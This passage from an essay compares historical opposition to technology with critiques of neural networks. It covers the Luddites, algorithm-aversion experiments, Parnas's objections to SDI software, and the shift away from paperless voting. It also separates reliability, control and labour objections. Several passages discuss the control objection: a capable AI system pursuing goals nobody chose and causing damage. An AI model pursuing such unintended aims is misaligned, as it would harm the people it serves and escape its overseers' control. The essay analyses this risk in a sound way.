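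Two weeks later the hosiers recommended a return to the old prices, and the county was fairly quiet over the summer, but the agreement then broke down. In November a band attacked a hosier's house at Bulwell. Gunfire killed one of the attackers, and the others forced their way in and smashed his furniture and all his wide frames but left the standard ones. Luddites chose their targets by employer as much as by machine, and in later raids they also broke frames whose owners paid reduced rates and some that women worked.

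Eric Hobsbawm, in *The machine breakers* (1952), calls this "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters scattered across many villages could not easily organise a strike, and breaking a frame guaranteed that nobody else would work on it. Hobsbawm holds that the Midlands attacks were not aimed at new machinery, unlike the attacks further north on machines that replaced workers. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, destroyed shearing frames that did the same job. In Lancashire and Cheshire, cotton weavers attacked steam-powered looms.

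The croppers were also selective about what they destroyed, though not always. James Brook of Honley had already dismantled his new shearing frame when they came for it. They smashed the frame but left his other shears undamaged. At a larger workshop in Huddersfield, they destroyed thirty pairs of shears and some of the cloth.

Roberts (2017), in *Rural Luddism and the makeshift economy of the Nottinghamshire framework knitters*, counts 151 reported incidents in the Midlands up to February 1812, 124 of them in Nottinghamshire, mostly in villages. The groups varied widely in size. About forty men raided one Yorkshire mill and about three hundred another, while the crowd that attacked factories in Stockport grew to over 3,000 and included people who had seized food in Macclesfield the day before.

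Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands, at a time when textiles employed up to a million people, and describes them as an elite of skilled workers. That description fits the croppers better than the knitters. Around two-thirds of knitters worked in the coarser branches of their trade, where Roberts reports that they earned little more than a third of what a better-paid knitter could make. Active Luddites also had many sympathisers. Hobsbawm writes that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced one, although plenty of small masters must have known who had broken their frames.

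The movement became more violent in 1812. In April croppers attacked William Cartwright's fortified mill at Rawfolds, where he and a group of soldiers fatally shot two of them. Later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Roberts argues that historians have also made the Nottinghamshire knitters look too moderate. The knitters burned haystacks, stole weapons and forced householders to give them money. He points out that none of their complaints about the trade was new in 1811, and thinks that enclosure of common land, meagre poor relief and rising prices had taken away their other ways of getting by.

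The government responded with troops, spies and executions. Hobsbawm gives the usual figure of 12,000 troops, more than Wellington took to fight the French in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Breaking a frame already carried up to fourteen years' transportation, and in March 1812 Parliament made it punishable by death, although Lord Byron spoke against the bill. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged seventeen men, three of them for Horsfall's murder.

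The knitters had meanwhile tried to change the law. In April 1812 they collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill against "frauds and abuses" in their trade. The House of Lords rejected it in July. The last major attack came in 1816, when John Heathcot's lace firm in Loughborough cut wages by a third. According to Navickas in *Loughborough Luddism and the Pentrich Rising*, sixteen men entered the factory that June and destroyed over fifty of his frames.

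### Whether the stockings were shoddy

The knitters complained about bad stockings as well as low wages. They shaped traditional stockings on the frame, which gave them finished edges. "Cut-ups" were stockings cut from a flat sheet of cloth, knitted on a wide frame, and sewn up at the back. The knitters believed that a royal charter from Charles II banned such goods and allowed them to destroy the frames that made them.

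The knitters were probably right that cut-ups were worse. Cutting a knitted fabric leaves open loops along the edge, which can unravel if the seam gives way. The knitters had never objected to wide frames for making pantaloons, which suggests that they objected to the product rather than the width of the frame. But most of the testimony comes from people in the trade or sympathetic to the knitters. The Nottingham Review, for example, closely followed the workers' own case when it described the goods as "deceptive to the eye" in December 1811.

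A worse stocking at a lower price can still be a good bargain for a customer who knows what she is buying. Deception is a more serious charge, and in 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how it can ruin honest producers. Suppose a good stocking is worth 3 shillings to a buyer and costs 2½ to make, while a bad one is worth 1 shilling. If half the stockings on sale are bad and nobody can tell them apart, a sensible buyer will pay no more than the average value, 2 shillings. Anyone making good stockings then loses money on each one, so only the bad ones stay on the market. The knitters therefore had good reason to fear for their trade's reputation if customers could not check quality, even if every hosier told the truth about his own goods.

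The complaint about quality does not explain everything the Luddites broke. A frame whose owner paid too little could still make a good stocking. Binfield (2004) notes in *Writings of the Luddites* that Yorkshire's shearing frames could not match the finish of hand-cropped cloth. But the croppers would have had just as much reason to fear a frame that did better work than they did. The Luddites had a stake in whether machine-made goods were worse, which is a reason to look for other evidence but not to assume they were wrong. Their claim that cut-ups wore out sooner, for example, could have been tested by wearing a pair.

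### How the name became an insult

The Luddites named themselves after Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice knitter who flattened his needles with a hammer when his master told him to "square his needles" (adjust his frame). There is no good evidence that he existed. Letter writers in all three regions signed his name to their threats, and a Nottinghamshire song praised him for attacking only wide frames and employers who cut prices.

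Randall blames Victorian pride in industry for turning "Luddite" into a word for someone blindly hostile to machines. The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow used it this way in 1959, when he called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites" for failing to understand the industrial revolution. Hobsbawm had already written his essay, partly to answer fellow historians who still thought machine-breaking pointless. In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson set out to rescue the Luddite cropper and others like him from "the enormous condescension of posterity", though he conceded that their hostility to the new industry may have been backward-looking.

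Some recent admirers oversimplify the Luddites. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) presents them as people who feared the effects of machines and the power of those who controlled them, not the machines themselves. This description fits the Nottinghamshire knitters, who had used frames all their lives, but it fits less well the man who wrote to a Yorkshire workshop owner about "those detestable Shearing Frames". He told the owner to pull them down within about a week and offered no terms for keeping them.

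Economists use the term "Luddite fallacy" for the belief that labour-saving machines must cause lasting mass unemployment. The error is to assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Ignoring the cost of yarn and frames, suppose 100 knitters each earn 10 shillings a week and together make 1,000 pairs of stockings a week, which sell for 1 shilling a pair. A new frame then doubles what each knitter can make, and the price falls by half. If customers now buy 1,600 pairs a week, the trade needs 80 knitters. Customers spend 800 shillings on stockings instead of 1,000, and the 200 they save can pay 20 people at the same wage to make something else.

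Total employment has not changed, but 20 knitters have lost their trade. They may lack the skills for the new jobs or live too far from them, and the new jobs may take years to appear. By about 1817, of 3,378 Yorkshire shearmen counted, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had work for only part of the week. Wages in general lagged behind productivity for decades in the early nineteenth century.

In 1816 the radical journalist William Cobbett put the economists' argument to the Luddites, telling them that employers who saved on wages would spend the money on wages elsewhere. Griffin shows that by 1831 Cobbett had changed his mind about threshing machines and would rather see labourers thresh by hand than do useless work half-fed. The economist David Ricardo also came to believe that machinery could harm workers. The Luddites mostly made claims about their own trades, and the croppers' claim was true.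 The fallacy concerns jobs across the whole economy, so citing it does not refute the croppers, and it is irrelevant to the objection that a machine is unsafe.

### Alarm about writing, print and radio

Some of the best-known opponents of new technology were not objecting to a machine, and most of them were not at risk of losing a job. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because he thinks people will stop exercising their memories and will seem wise without being so. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions, since it repeats the same words whatever the reader asks.

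In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a monk on the Venetian island of Murano, appealed to the city's ruler against the printing press. According to Transformer, he complained that printers sold indecent books so cheaply that even young girls were learning about sin from Ovid. He was also a scribe, and monasteries like his earned money by copying manuscripts. He wrote that printers swilled wine while the Italian writer lived "like a beast in a stall". His moral objection to the books' content was independent of his economic objection to scribes' loss of income.

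Psychologists have studied this kind of alarm as a recurring pattern. Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. In the cycle Orben describes, the public tends to become worried about a medium that children have taken up, and politicians ask scientists for an answer. The scientists start again with little theory carried over from the last medium, and before they reach firm conclusions, public attention moves to a newer one, as it did from radio to television, video games and social media.

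This pattern is a good reason to ask worried critics for evidence, but it does not show that their worries are false, because Orben's complaint is that research arrives too late to tell. Critics of neural networks make some claims that research has not yet settled, such as the claim that chatbots will stop students from learning to think. The claim that a particular network missed 19 defective parts out of 110 is different, because anyone with the parts can check it.

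### Aversion as psychologists measure it

Psychologists began measuring fear of computers in the 1980s. In 1987, Robert Heinssen, Carol Glass and Luanne Knight published the Computer Anxiety Rating Scale, a widely used questionnaire that asks people to agree or disagree with 19 statements. People with high scores expected to do worse when they had to use a computer, and they did. The questionnaire measures how someone feels about computers in general, not whether a given computer works, so a person with a high score may still be right that a particular computer is faulty.

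Later research looks at choices instead of feelings. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to use a superior algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model also made predictions for these students. Before the real task, some participants made practice forecasts and learned how accurate they were, some saw the model's practice forecasts and their accuracy, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

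Roughly two-thirds of people who had not seen the model at work chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Most participants who had seen the model outperform them still chose their own forecasts. Across the three experiments that used this task, human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's.

This was not quite technophobia, because the participants started out willing to use the model and changed their minds in response to evidence about it. Their mistake was to judge its errors against perfection instead of against the larger errors in their own forecasts. Giving people a little control largely solved the problem. In a second paper, from 2018, Dietvorst and his colleagues found that about three-quarters of participants chose the model when they could adjust each forecast slightly, compared with 32% when they could not change the forecasts.

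Other experiments have found the opposite preference. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them advice, and let them guess again. Everyone received the same number, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

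weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

Someone who guessed 150 pounds, was advised 160 and changed their guess to 155 would score 0.5. The average score was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Ordinary participants also favoured algorithms when forecasting things like the popularity of songs. Professional national security forecasters gave the algorithm less weight, which made their forecasts less accurate.

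Whether people had seen the algorithm make a mistake helps reconcile the two sets of results. Logg's participants had not, and neither had the people in Dietvorst's experiment who mostly chose the model. Benedikt Berger and colleagues (2021) tested this directly and found no difference in how much people relied on a human adviser and an algorithm when both were unfamiliar. Once people had seen both make errors, they relied less on the algorithm than on the human, but the gap closed if the algorithm visibly improved with experience.

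So a person may trust an algorithm too much before seeing it fail and too little afterwards. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms show how dangerous too much trust can be. A critic who abandons a network over one ridiculous answer may be trusting it too little. But a critic who has measured how often the network fails, and compared it with the people or software it would replace, has done what Dietvorst's participants failed to do.

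### Neo-Luddites and Winner's experiment

In the 1990s a small group of American writers took up the Luddite name for a much broader cause. Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist, published a neo-Luddite manifesto in 1990. She denied being against technology as such, but wanted to dismantle several kinds of it, including nuclear power, genetic engineering, television and computers. Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on a New York stage in 1995. That year he also published a history of the Luddites, which in Binfield's view recast them as opponents of technology in general.

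Sale objected to computers whether or not they worked well, and a more reliable computer would have alarmed him more. He bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020, and the judge they had chosen awarded the bet to Kelly. Sale had very little in common with the Nottinghamshire knitters, who wanted to go on using their frames at the old prices.

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed a more useful approach, "epistemological Luddism", meaning Luddism as a way of finding things out. He thought that people get so used to a technology that they can no longer see how it has changed their habits and institutions. He suggested that groups agree to give up a device or system for a while and study what happens. They could start by leaving a system unrepaired when it broke down, rather than by smashing it.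 Afterwards they might decide to take it back, perhaps in a different form.

A hospital that uses a neural network to help screen mammograms could try this by switching the network off for a month and having two radiologists read every scan, as they did before. The hospital would find out which appointments, staffing levels and other routines had come to depend on the network, and whether the radiologists still read as well without it. If they did not, the hospital would have lost its backup for the network. A month would be too short to measure how often the network misses a rare tumour.

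## Earlier technologies that experts rejected as untrustworthy

Computer specialists campaigned against two major systems, a missile shield in the 1980s and voting machines in the 2000s, because nobody could justify trusting their software. People wrote both kinds of software line by line, so the specialists' complaints had nothing to do with neural networks.

### Parnas and the missile shield

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners wanted to destroy Soviet missiles and warheads in flight, using sensors and weapons in orbit and rockets on the ground. The whole battle might last half an hour, so computers would have to run most of it.

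David Parnas earned $1,000 a day on a panel that advised the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and gave his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years, and he told the New York Times (1985) that he did not object to weapons development in general.

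Parnas argued that the programmers would not know what to write. Software that aims weapons depends on assumptions about the targets, and the Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. It could also destroy part of the shield, so nobody could predict which computers and sensors would still work. He rejected mathematical proof as a solution for the same reason, since nobody could write a trustworthy specification for this battle.

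The programmers could not test the software realistically either, because nobody could stage a full nuclear attack. Crews test even small changes to an aircraft's software on the ground and then in flights under near-battle conditions, and faults still appear in combat.

Parnas thought that military software becomes reliable only because programmers keep repairing it in the field. Helicopters carried programmers out to Navy ships, and trucks used in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile shield could not be repaired this way, because the nuclear war would be over before anyone could find a fault and correct it, and there would be no second attempt. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded." His conclusion is about whether anyone could justifiably trust the shield, so it would be true even if the shield happened to work.

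A smaller missile defence later failed in the way he described. In February 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A small timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran for about 100 hours, far longer than its designers had expected. The corrected software arrived the next day.

### The replies

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a July 1985 draft, *Computing for SDI*, that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a letter that month, he accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence to help the campaign against SDI. His claim about verification is true but doesn't answer Parnas's essays, which relied on the lack of a specification and of realistic tests. Parnas had invited the reply, though, by telling the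 Los Angeles Times that the obstacles were "very fundamental mathematical problems". Charles Seitz, who stayed on the panel, told the same newspaper that he wasn't convinced either way.

The rest of the panel gave a better answer that December in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*. They agreed that software of this size would contain errors, and they criticised the programme's contractors for designing the weapons first and leaving the software for later. But they thought engineers could build adequate software within several years if the design changed so that small groups of satellites fought largely on their own. The panel found that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20% in certain cases and made the system much harder to test.

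The panel also pointed out that nobody had ever tested all of America's nuclear missiles at once. Commanders trusted them because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 tests out of 20, they can expect about 80% of a large number to hit theirs.

This reply depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a shield has 1,000 interceptors and each works 80% of the time. If they fail independently, between 760 and 840 will almost certainly work in any battle. Now suppose they all run the same program, and a fault in it disables all of them in one battle out of five. The average is still 800, but there is a 20% chance that none will work. Testing a single interceptor on many days would show about 80% reliability in both cases. The panel's loose design removes some causes of joint failure, such as an overloaded central computer,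 but not a shared mistake about what Soviet decoys look like.

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to examine the dispute, and Parnas and Seitz sat on the advisory panel. In *SDI* (1988) the office found a significant probability that the shield would suffer a "catastrophic failure", a loss of at least 90% of its performance, the first time anyone used it in a real war. SDI officials replied that the armed forces had deployed the Minuteman missile and the AEGIS ship defence system without testing them fully. Minuteman is a poor comparison, because each missile can work alone. AEGIS is closer, but its crews could practise against real aircraft and missiles, and a navy can repair its ships' software after a first battle.

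The two sides also judged the shield against different goals. Parnas used Reagan's stated goal and asked whether the United States could safely rely on the shield. The rest of the panel did not expect a near-perfect defence from early versions, which only had to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A shield of doubtful quality might do that, since the planners would not know how well it worked either. But no American president could trust such a shield enough to give up nuclear weapons, so both sides could be right about the goals they had in mind.

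Nobody ever built the full system. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of SDI, which had cost over $30 billion, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor. Aspin said it was ending because the threat of a massive Soviet attack had ended (Roanoke Times, 1993). Spring (1993), in *Aspin's "Star Wars" Deception*, complained that he had merely renamed the programme. The work moved towards defences against short-range missiles and limited attacks, and in 2025 President Trump revived the idea of putting interceptors in orbit. Parnas had written that he did not expect twenty more years of research to make the software possible. The programme ended eight years later for other reasons, so its end is very weak evidence that he was right.

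### Voting without paper

In early 2003, Santa Clara County, California, was about to spend $20 million on touch-screen voting machines that kept only an electronic record of each vote. David Dill, a computer scientist at Stanford, spoke against them at a public meeting and started a petition. In its text, published in Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*, the signers said they favoured using technology to solve difficult problems. They wanted election officials to stop buying machines that didn't give each voter a permanent record to check before casting the vote, and to replace or modify the ones they had. Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks* counted 88 computer scientists and technologists among the early signers, and more than 10,000 people eventually endorsed the petition.

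Dill researched how to prove hardware and software correct, but he did not ask for such a proof for voting machines. The petition describes how a programmer at the manufacturer could make the machine record a few votes for the wrong party only on election day. Tests before the election would not detect this, and nobody could reconstruct the real votes afterwards.

In testimony to the US Senate, Dill (2005) compared paperless voting machines to scribes who write down each person's vote in private and never let anyone see what they wrote. People would reject such scribes even without evidence that any had cheated. He argued that an election has to convince the losers that they lost, as well as count the votes accurately. He said his request for paper was "not based on nostalgia". Most voters can read a paper ballot without a computer, and poll workers know how to guard one.

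Officials could already buy the equipment Dill wanted. Voters could mark paper ballots for an optical scanner to count, or use a touch screen that printed a ballot. Dill told the senators that scanners cost a small fraction of the price of touch screens, and that Miami-Dade County was considering scrapping a touch-screen system it had bought three years earlier for $24.5 million. Some campaigners for disabled voters objected that paper would stop blind people from voting without help. Dill replied that machines already existed to help blind voters mark and check a paper ballot.

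### Rivest's idea of software independence

Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, and John Wack of the US standards institute NIST turned this demand into a general principle in *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (2006). They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected fault or change in its software cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. An optical scanner with paper ballots can meet this definition even if its software is full of faults, because people can count the ballots by hand. Even good software cannot make a paperless touch screen meet it, because there are no paper ballots to check the result against.

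Checking the outcome takes surprisingly little work. Suppose a scanner reports that Ann beat Bob by 52% to 48%, and keeps a record of how it read each ballot. If Ann didn't really win, the scanner must have misread at least 2% of the ballots, since each vote moved from Bob to Ann changes the gap by two. An official draws n ballots at random and compares each with the scanner's record. The chance of finding no misread ballot is then at most

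0.98ⁿ,

which falls below 5% at n = 149. The number is the same for a town and for a country of 80 million voters. The official would need a larger sample for a closer result, or to allow for a few innocent misreadings.

This is much better than testing the scanner beforehand, because the official only has to show that the scanner worked. Testers would have to show that it will work on election day, when somebody may have tampered with it.

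The audit is useless if the paper ballots are wrong. In 2020 Matthew Bernhard and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a mock election with machines that secretly changed one vote on each printed ballot. Without prompting, only about 7% of voters told a poll worker. Hand-marked ballots avoid this problem, which is a good reason to prefer them for voters who can use a pen.

### The German ruling and the return to paper

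Germany first used electronic voting machines in the 1999 European election, according to the Federal Returning Officer's *Voting machines*. The Library of Congress's *Germany* (2009) reports that 39 voting districts used them in the 2005 federal election and that two voters complained. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court decided that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge. The machines did not allow this, so the court ruled that their use had been unconstitutional. It let the election result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had made mistakes.

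The German rule is stricter than Rivest and Wack's principle. Rivest and Wack also accept some cryptographic systems, in which voters can confirm mathematically that officials counted their votes. Most citizens could not follow the mathematics, so such a system would probably fail the German rule even if every cryptographer approved of it. The court did not forbid electronic voting outright, but Germans have voted on paper in federal elections since.

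Dutch campaigners had tampered with similar machines in 2006, and the Dutch government responded with a moratorium, according to EDRi's *No e-voting in Germany*. The campaigners also made one machine play chess to show that it was an ordinary computer. Dutch voters went back to marking paper with a red pencil. Ireland spent more than €50 million on machines of the same make, tried them in a few constituencies in 2002, and sold them for scrap in 2012. By June 2005, 22 US states required a paper record that voters could check, and by 2024 nearly all American voters lived in places where their votes left a paper record.

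Brazil still uses its paperless voting machines, which it adopted nationwide in 2000. They replaced a slow hand count that was vulnerable to fraud, and nobody has proved that anyone changed an election result through them. Dill's prediction about losers has a mixed record too. Many supporters of Jair Bolsonaro refused to believe that he had lost in 2022, and Brazil had no ballots to recount. Georgia had paper ballots to check after the American election of 2020 and counted about five million of them by hand, but many supporters of Donald Trump still did not believe the result.

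### How far the cases resemble neural networks

Parnas and Dill were specialists in the kind of system they rejected. Parnas kept advising the Navy about software, and Dill kept building tools to verify it, so neither wanted to do without computers. Readers could also infer what would change the two men's minds. Dill listed products that officials could buy. Parnas had no such remedy, but he described the conditions under which he had seen software cope with failures: engineers could predict the likely ones from experience, parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. The shield met none of these conditions.

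An essay in Communications of the ACM argues that scientists should warn the public about AI, and cites Parnas's resignation as a model. It describes the most menacing risk as "stuff that does not work". Its main example is a translation program that confused who loved whom in a Russian sentence, a mistake that current systems rarely make. The essay does not call for abandoning AI.

Parnas's case against the shield applies to few ordinary uses of neural networks. A hospital can test a network on real mammograms, keep the old procedure running beside it, and correct mistakes before relying on it more. His case applies much better where an enemy chooses the inputs and there may be no chance to recover from the first failure, as in a network that controls missile defences. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about superintelligence, which they think nobody could test safely or correct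 after a mistake. But they expect a system that succeeds at the wrong task, whereas Parnas expected the shield to fail at its task. He could also cite decades of experience with military software, while they have no past cases to draw on. His argument does not support simply replacing networks with handwritten rules either, because the shield's software would have been handwritten.

The voting case provides a test for neural networks, which is whether an undetected error in the network could cause an error in the result that nobody could find. If a network sorts benefit claims and the office keeps every claim, staff can look for errors by deciding a random sample again by hand, including claims the network rejected. Later checks aren't enough for a driverless car, because they can't undo a crash. The test also requires a right answer that people can establish for themselves. They can do this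 for a cross on a ballot, but two radiologists may disagree about a shadow on a scan.

Dill's demand was also unusually easy to meet, because paper ballots already did nearly everything the machines did and many places had never stopped using them. Nobody has an equally good substitute for a neural network that transcribes speech. A critic who wants to copy Dill's success should therefore start with uses such as benefit decisions, where officials already have written rules they could use instead.

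### Whether opposition always fails

Transformer argues that people who oppose a new technology have rarely won, and that the backlash against AI will probably fail too. It mentions complaints about printing, newspapers and radio, and the Luddites' defeat. These people objected that a technology would corrupt its users or take away people's work. None of the examples is a technology that people gave up because it was dangerous, so they provide very little evidence about how often safety objections succeed.

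Such lists also have a selection problem, because abandoned technologies are easy to forget. Suppose experts call 100 new technologies unsafe, and people abandon 30 of them. Someone who later looks at the technologies in use will find only the other 70. The experts' objections will seem to have failed every time, though they succeeded in 30 cases.

Hydrogen airships are one example. In October 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France and burned, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Britain then scrapped its sister ship, the R100, which had flown to Canada and back. After the Hindenburg burned in New Jersey in 1937, killing 36 people, airlines stopped carrying passengers in hydrogen airships. Safety was only part of the reason, because aeroplanes were improving quickly and would probably have replaced airships anyway.

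Leaded petrol shows how much our judgement of a technology's critics depends on when we judge them. In 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead from exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. The following year, a government committee found no good grounds for a ban. A historian writing in 1960 would have considered Henderson an alarmist who had lost the argument. The United States began to remove the lead in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust gases. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

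In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept sending it back because the evidence of safety was too poor. She did not know that the drug caused severe birth defects, which doctors in Germany and Australia reported in late 1961. Thousands of affected babies had been born by then, very few of them in the United States. The agency approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. Regulators could reject the drug for one use and allow it for another, and some critics would treat neural networks the same way.

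Experts have also raised safety alarms that proved unfounded, and leaving out those cases would create the opposite bias. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments that moved genes between species. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Like Parnas and Dill, they were specialists who objected to certain uses of their own methods. In 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to resume most of the work with precautions such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria.

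Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health then tested the fear. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The institutes relaxed their rules over the next few years, and by 1982 diabetics could buy insulin made by altered bacteria. Berg and his colleagues had asked for a delay until somebody had measured the danger, so they had no reason to keep objecting when the measurements were reassuring.

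## How a safety objection differs from a labour objection

A safety objection is opposition to a technology because it may hurt people by failing or misbehaving, while a labour objection is opposition to it because it lowers wages, removes jobs or weakens workers' bargaining power. Measurements could settle Berg's objection, which concerns safety. No measurement of quality would have reassured a Yorkshire cropper, whose objection concerned labour, because he had most to fear from a shearing frame that worked well.

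Critics of neural networks make two safety objections. Boiten and Parnas question reliability, arguing that a system fails too often or too unpredictably. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with control, and argue that a capable system may pursue goals nobody chose.

| | Reliability objection | Control objection | Labour objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the objector fears | the system fails at its task | the system succeeds at something nobody wanted | the system takes over paid work |
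| Who would suffer | patients, passengers, customers, bystanders | possibly everyone | workers and the people who live on their wages |
| Evidence that would answer it | a low enough failure rate in real use | good reason to think that people know the system's aims or can stop it | figures for jobs, pay and hours in the trade |
| Remedy | tests, guards, limits on use | a halt, or a dependable way to control the system | guaranteed jobs, compensation, a say in how employers use it |
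| If the system gets better at its task | weakens | grows, unless control improves as fast | usually grows |

When a hospital replaces nurses with software, it can meet much of the labour objection by giving the nurses generous redundancy pay, but this doesn't make the software any safer. Thorough testing can meet much of the safety objection, but the labour objection remains if the nurses are dismissed with nothing.

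### If the machine gets better

The sharpest way to tell these objections apart is to suppose that the machine improves at its job. Take a translator who charges £40 a page. A program costs £1 a page but garbles some pages, and each garbled page costs the customer £100. If p is the share of pages it garbles, the customer saves money by switching when

1 + 100p < 40,

which means when p is below 0.39. While the program garbles half the pages, it costs the customer £51 a page, and the translator keeps the work. Once it garbles only one page in ten, it costs £11, and she loses the work. The improvement cuts the customer's expected loss from garbled pages from £50 a page to £10, and it also puts the translator out of a job.

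A machine can take someone's job even if it works badly. A publisher may switch to machine translation while half the translations are still wrong, if its readers are the ones who have to deal with the garbled pages. The readers have a reliability objection and the translator has a labour objection, and a law that made the publisher pay for the damage would help them both. The Nottinghamshire knitters were in a similar position when they complained about cheap stockings. A better machine can also help a trade, if lower prices bring in enough new customers.

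The control objection gets stronger as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable system can do more damage if it has the wrong aim. A program that only suggests translations can't do much harm whatever it aims at, but one that runs a company's computers can. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, argue that an AI system doesn't become more moral just by becoming more intelligent, so greater intelligence alone can't reduce the danger, though better control could. If a new system could do ten times as much damage as the old one, developers could keep the expected damage the same by making the system ten times less likely to attempt that damage and succeed.

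*Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports a version of the improvement test that Simon Friis and James Riley gave to 2,357 American adults. Participants rated a sample of 940 occupations twice, once for today's AI and once for an imagined AI that did the job better than people and for less money. Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Participants still rejected AI in some occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however well it performed.

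Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, but their headline figures support a weaker claim. Participants initially didn't support automation in 70% of occupations, and they changed sides on two in five of those (28 percentage points). The survey is also a poor measure of labour objections because participants were mostly judging other people's jobs, and a cashier might answer differently about cashiers. Poznań University of Economics and Business's *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* reports that 94–96% of participants accepted AI as a tool that supports human work, so hardly any objected to its presence in the workplace.

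### Objections that no improvement would answer

Someone who still objects after every improvement may have a good reason, or may simply dislike the technology. Technophobia is more likely if the objector cannot name a finding that would change their mind, or judges similar devices by different standards.

Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people a question close to the one about findings. Each participant considered five imagined AI systems, such as an AI lawyer or a diet planner, decided whether somebody should develop each one, and gave a condition that would reverse the decision. About 53% of the answers mentioned how well the system worked, including whether it was biased or protected privacy. About 42% mentioned effects on society, such as job losses and over-reliance. For systems that would do a professional's job, slightly more answers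 mentioned effects on society (51%) than how well the system worked (46%). One participant would turn against the AI lawyer if "it puts too many human lawyers out of work".

The four-point gap is too small to mean much, because Mun and colleagues sorted the answers with a language model that agreed only moderately with human readers on these two categories. But almost no one answered that nothing would change their mind.

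*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports, by contrast, that most opponents of AI in its two studies said their views would stay the same even if AI proved beneficial, though most participants did not oppose it. The wording of the questions may explain part of the contrast, because Mun and colleagues gave people an unfinished sentence ending in "if", which prompts them to name a condition. They also asked both supporters and opponents.

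Opponents who ignore a technology's benefits aren't necessarily technophobes. Someone who thinks it wrong to read other people's letters won't change her mind when she learns how useful it is, but she can name a fact that would matter, such as the writer's permission. An artist who objects to companies copying her work can also name one, such as proof that a company had licensed every picture it used. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello accepts that a moral objection to AI regardless of its consequences could be reasonable, but she asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how they come to treat things as moral issues.

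Pollsters have to ask about principles and consequences separately. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey on military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition with statements such as the claim that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms. It notes that these questions are less suited to finding people whose opposition depends on results. To find them, a pollster would have to ask about weapons that differ in how well they perform, how many civilians they harm, or whether they are legal.

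A person can consistently reject one device and accept a similar one if the two differ in ways that matter. Dill opposed paperless touch screens and accepted optical scanners, though both are computers, because only the scanners left ballots that people could check. A patient who won't let any neural network near her scans but uses one to filter her email can also defend her choice, because a lost email is usually much less dangerous than a misread scan. She would find it harder to justify accepting an unexplained opinion from a radiologist whose record is worse than the network's.

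*The AI Double Standard* (2024) is subtitled "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One". Judging AIs this way is reasonable when they are copies of the same network, since they share its faults, but it is a mistake to distrust a network that predicts the weather because a chatbot invented court cases.

### Artists who refuse image generators

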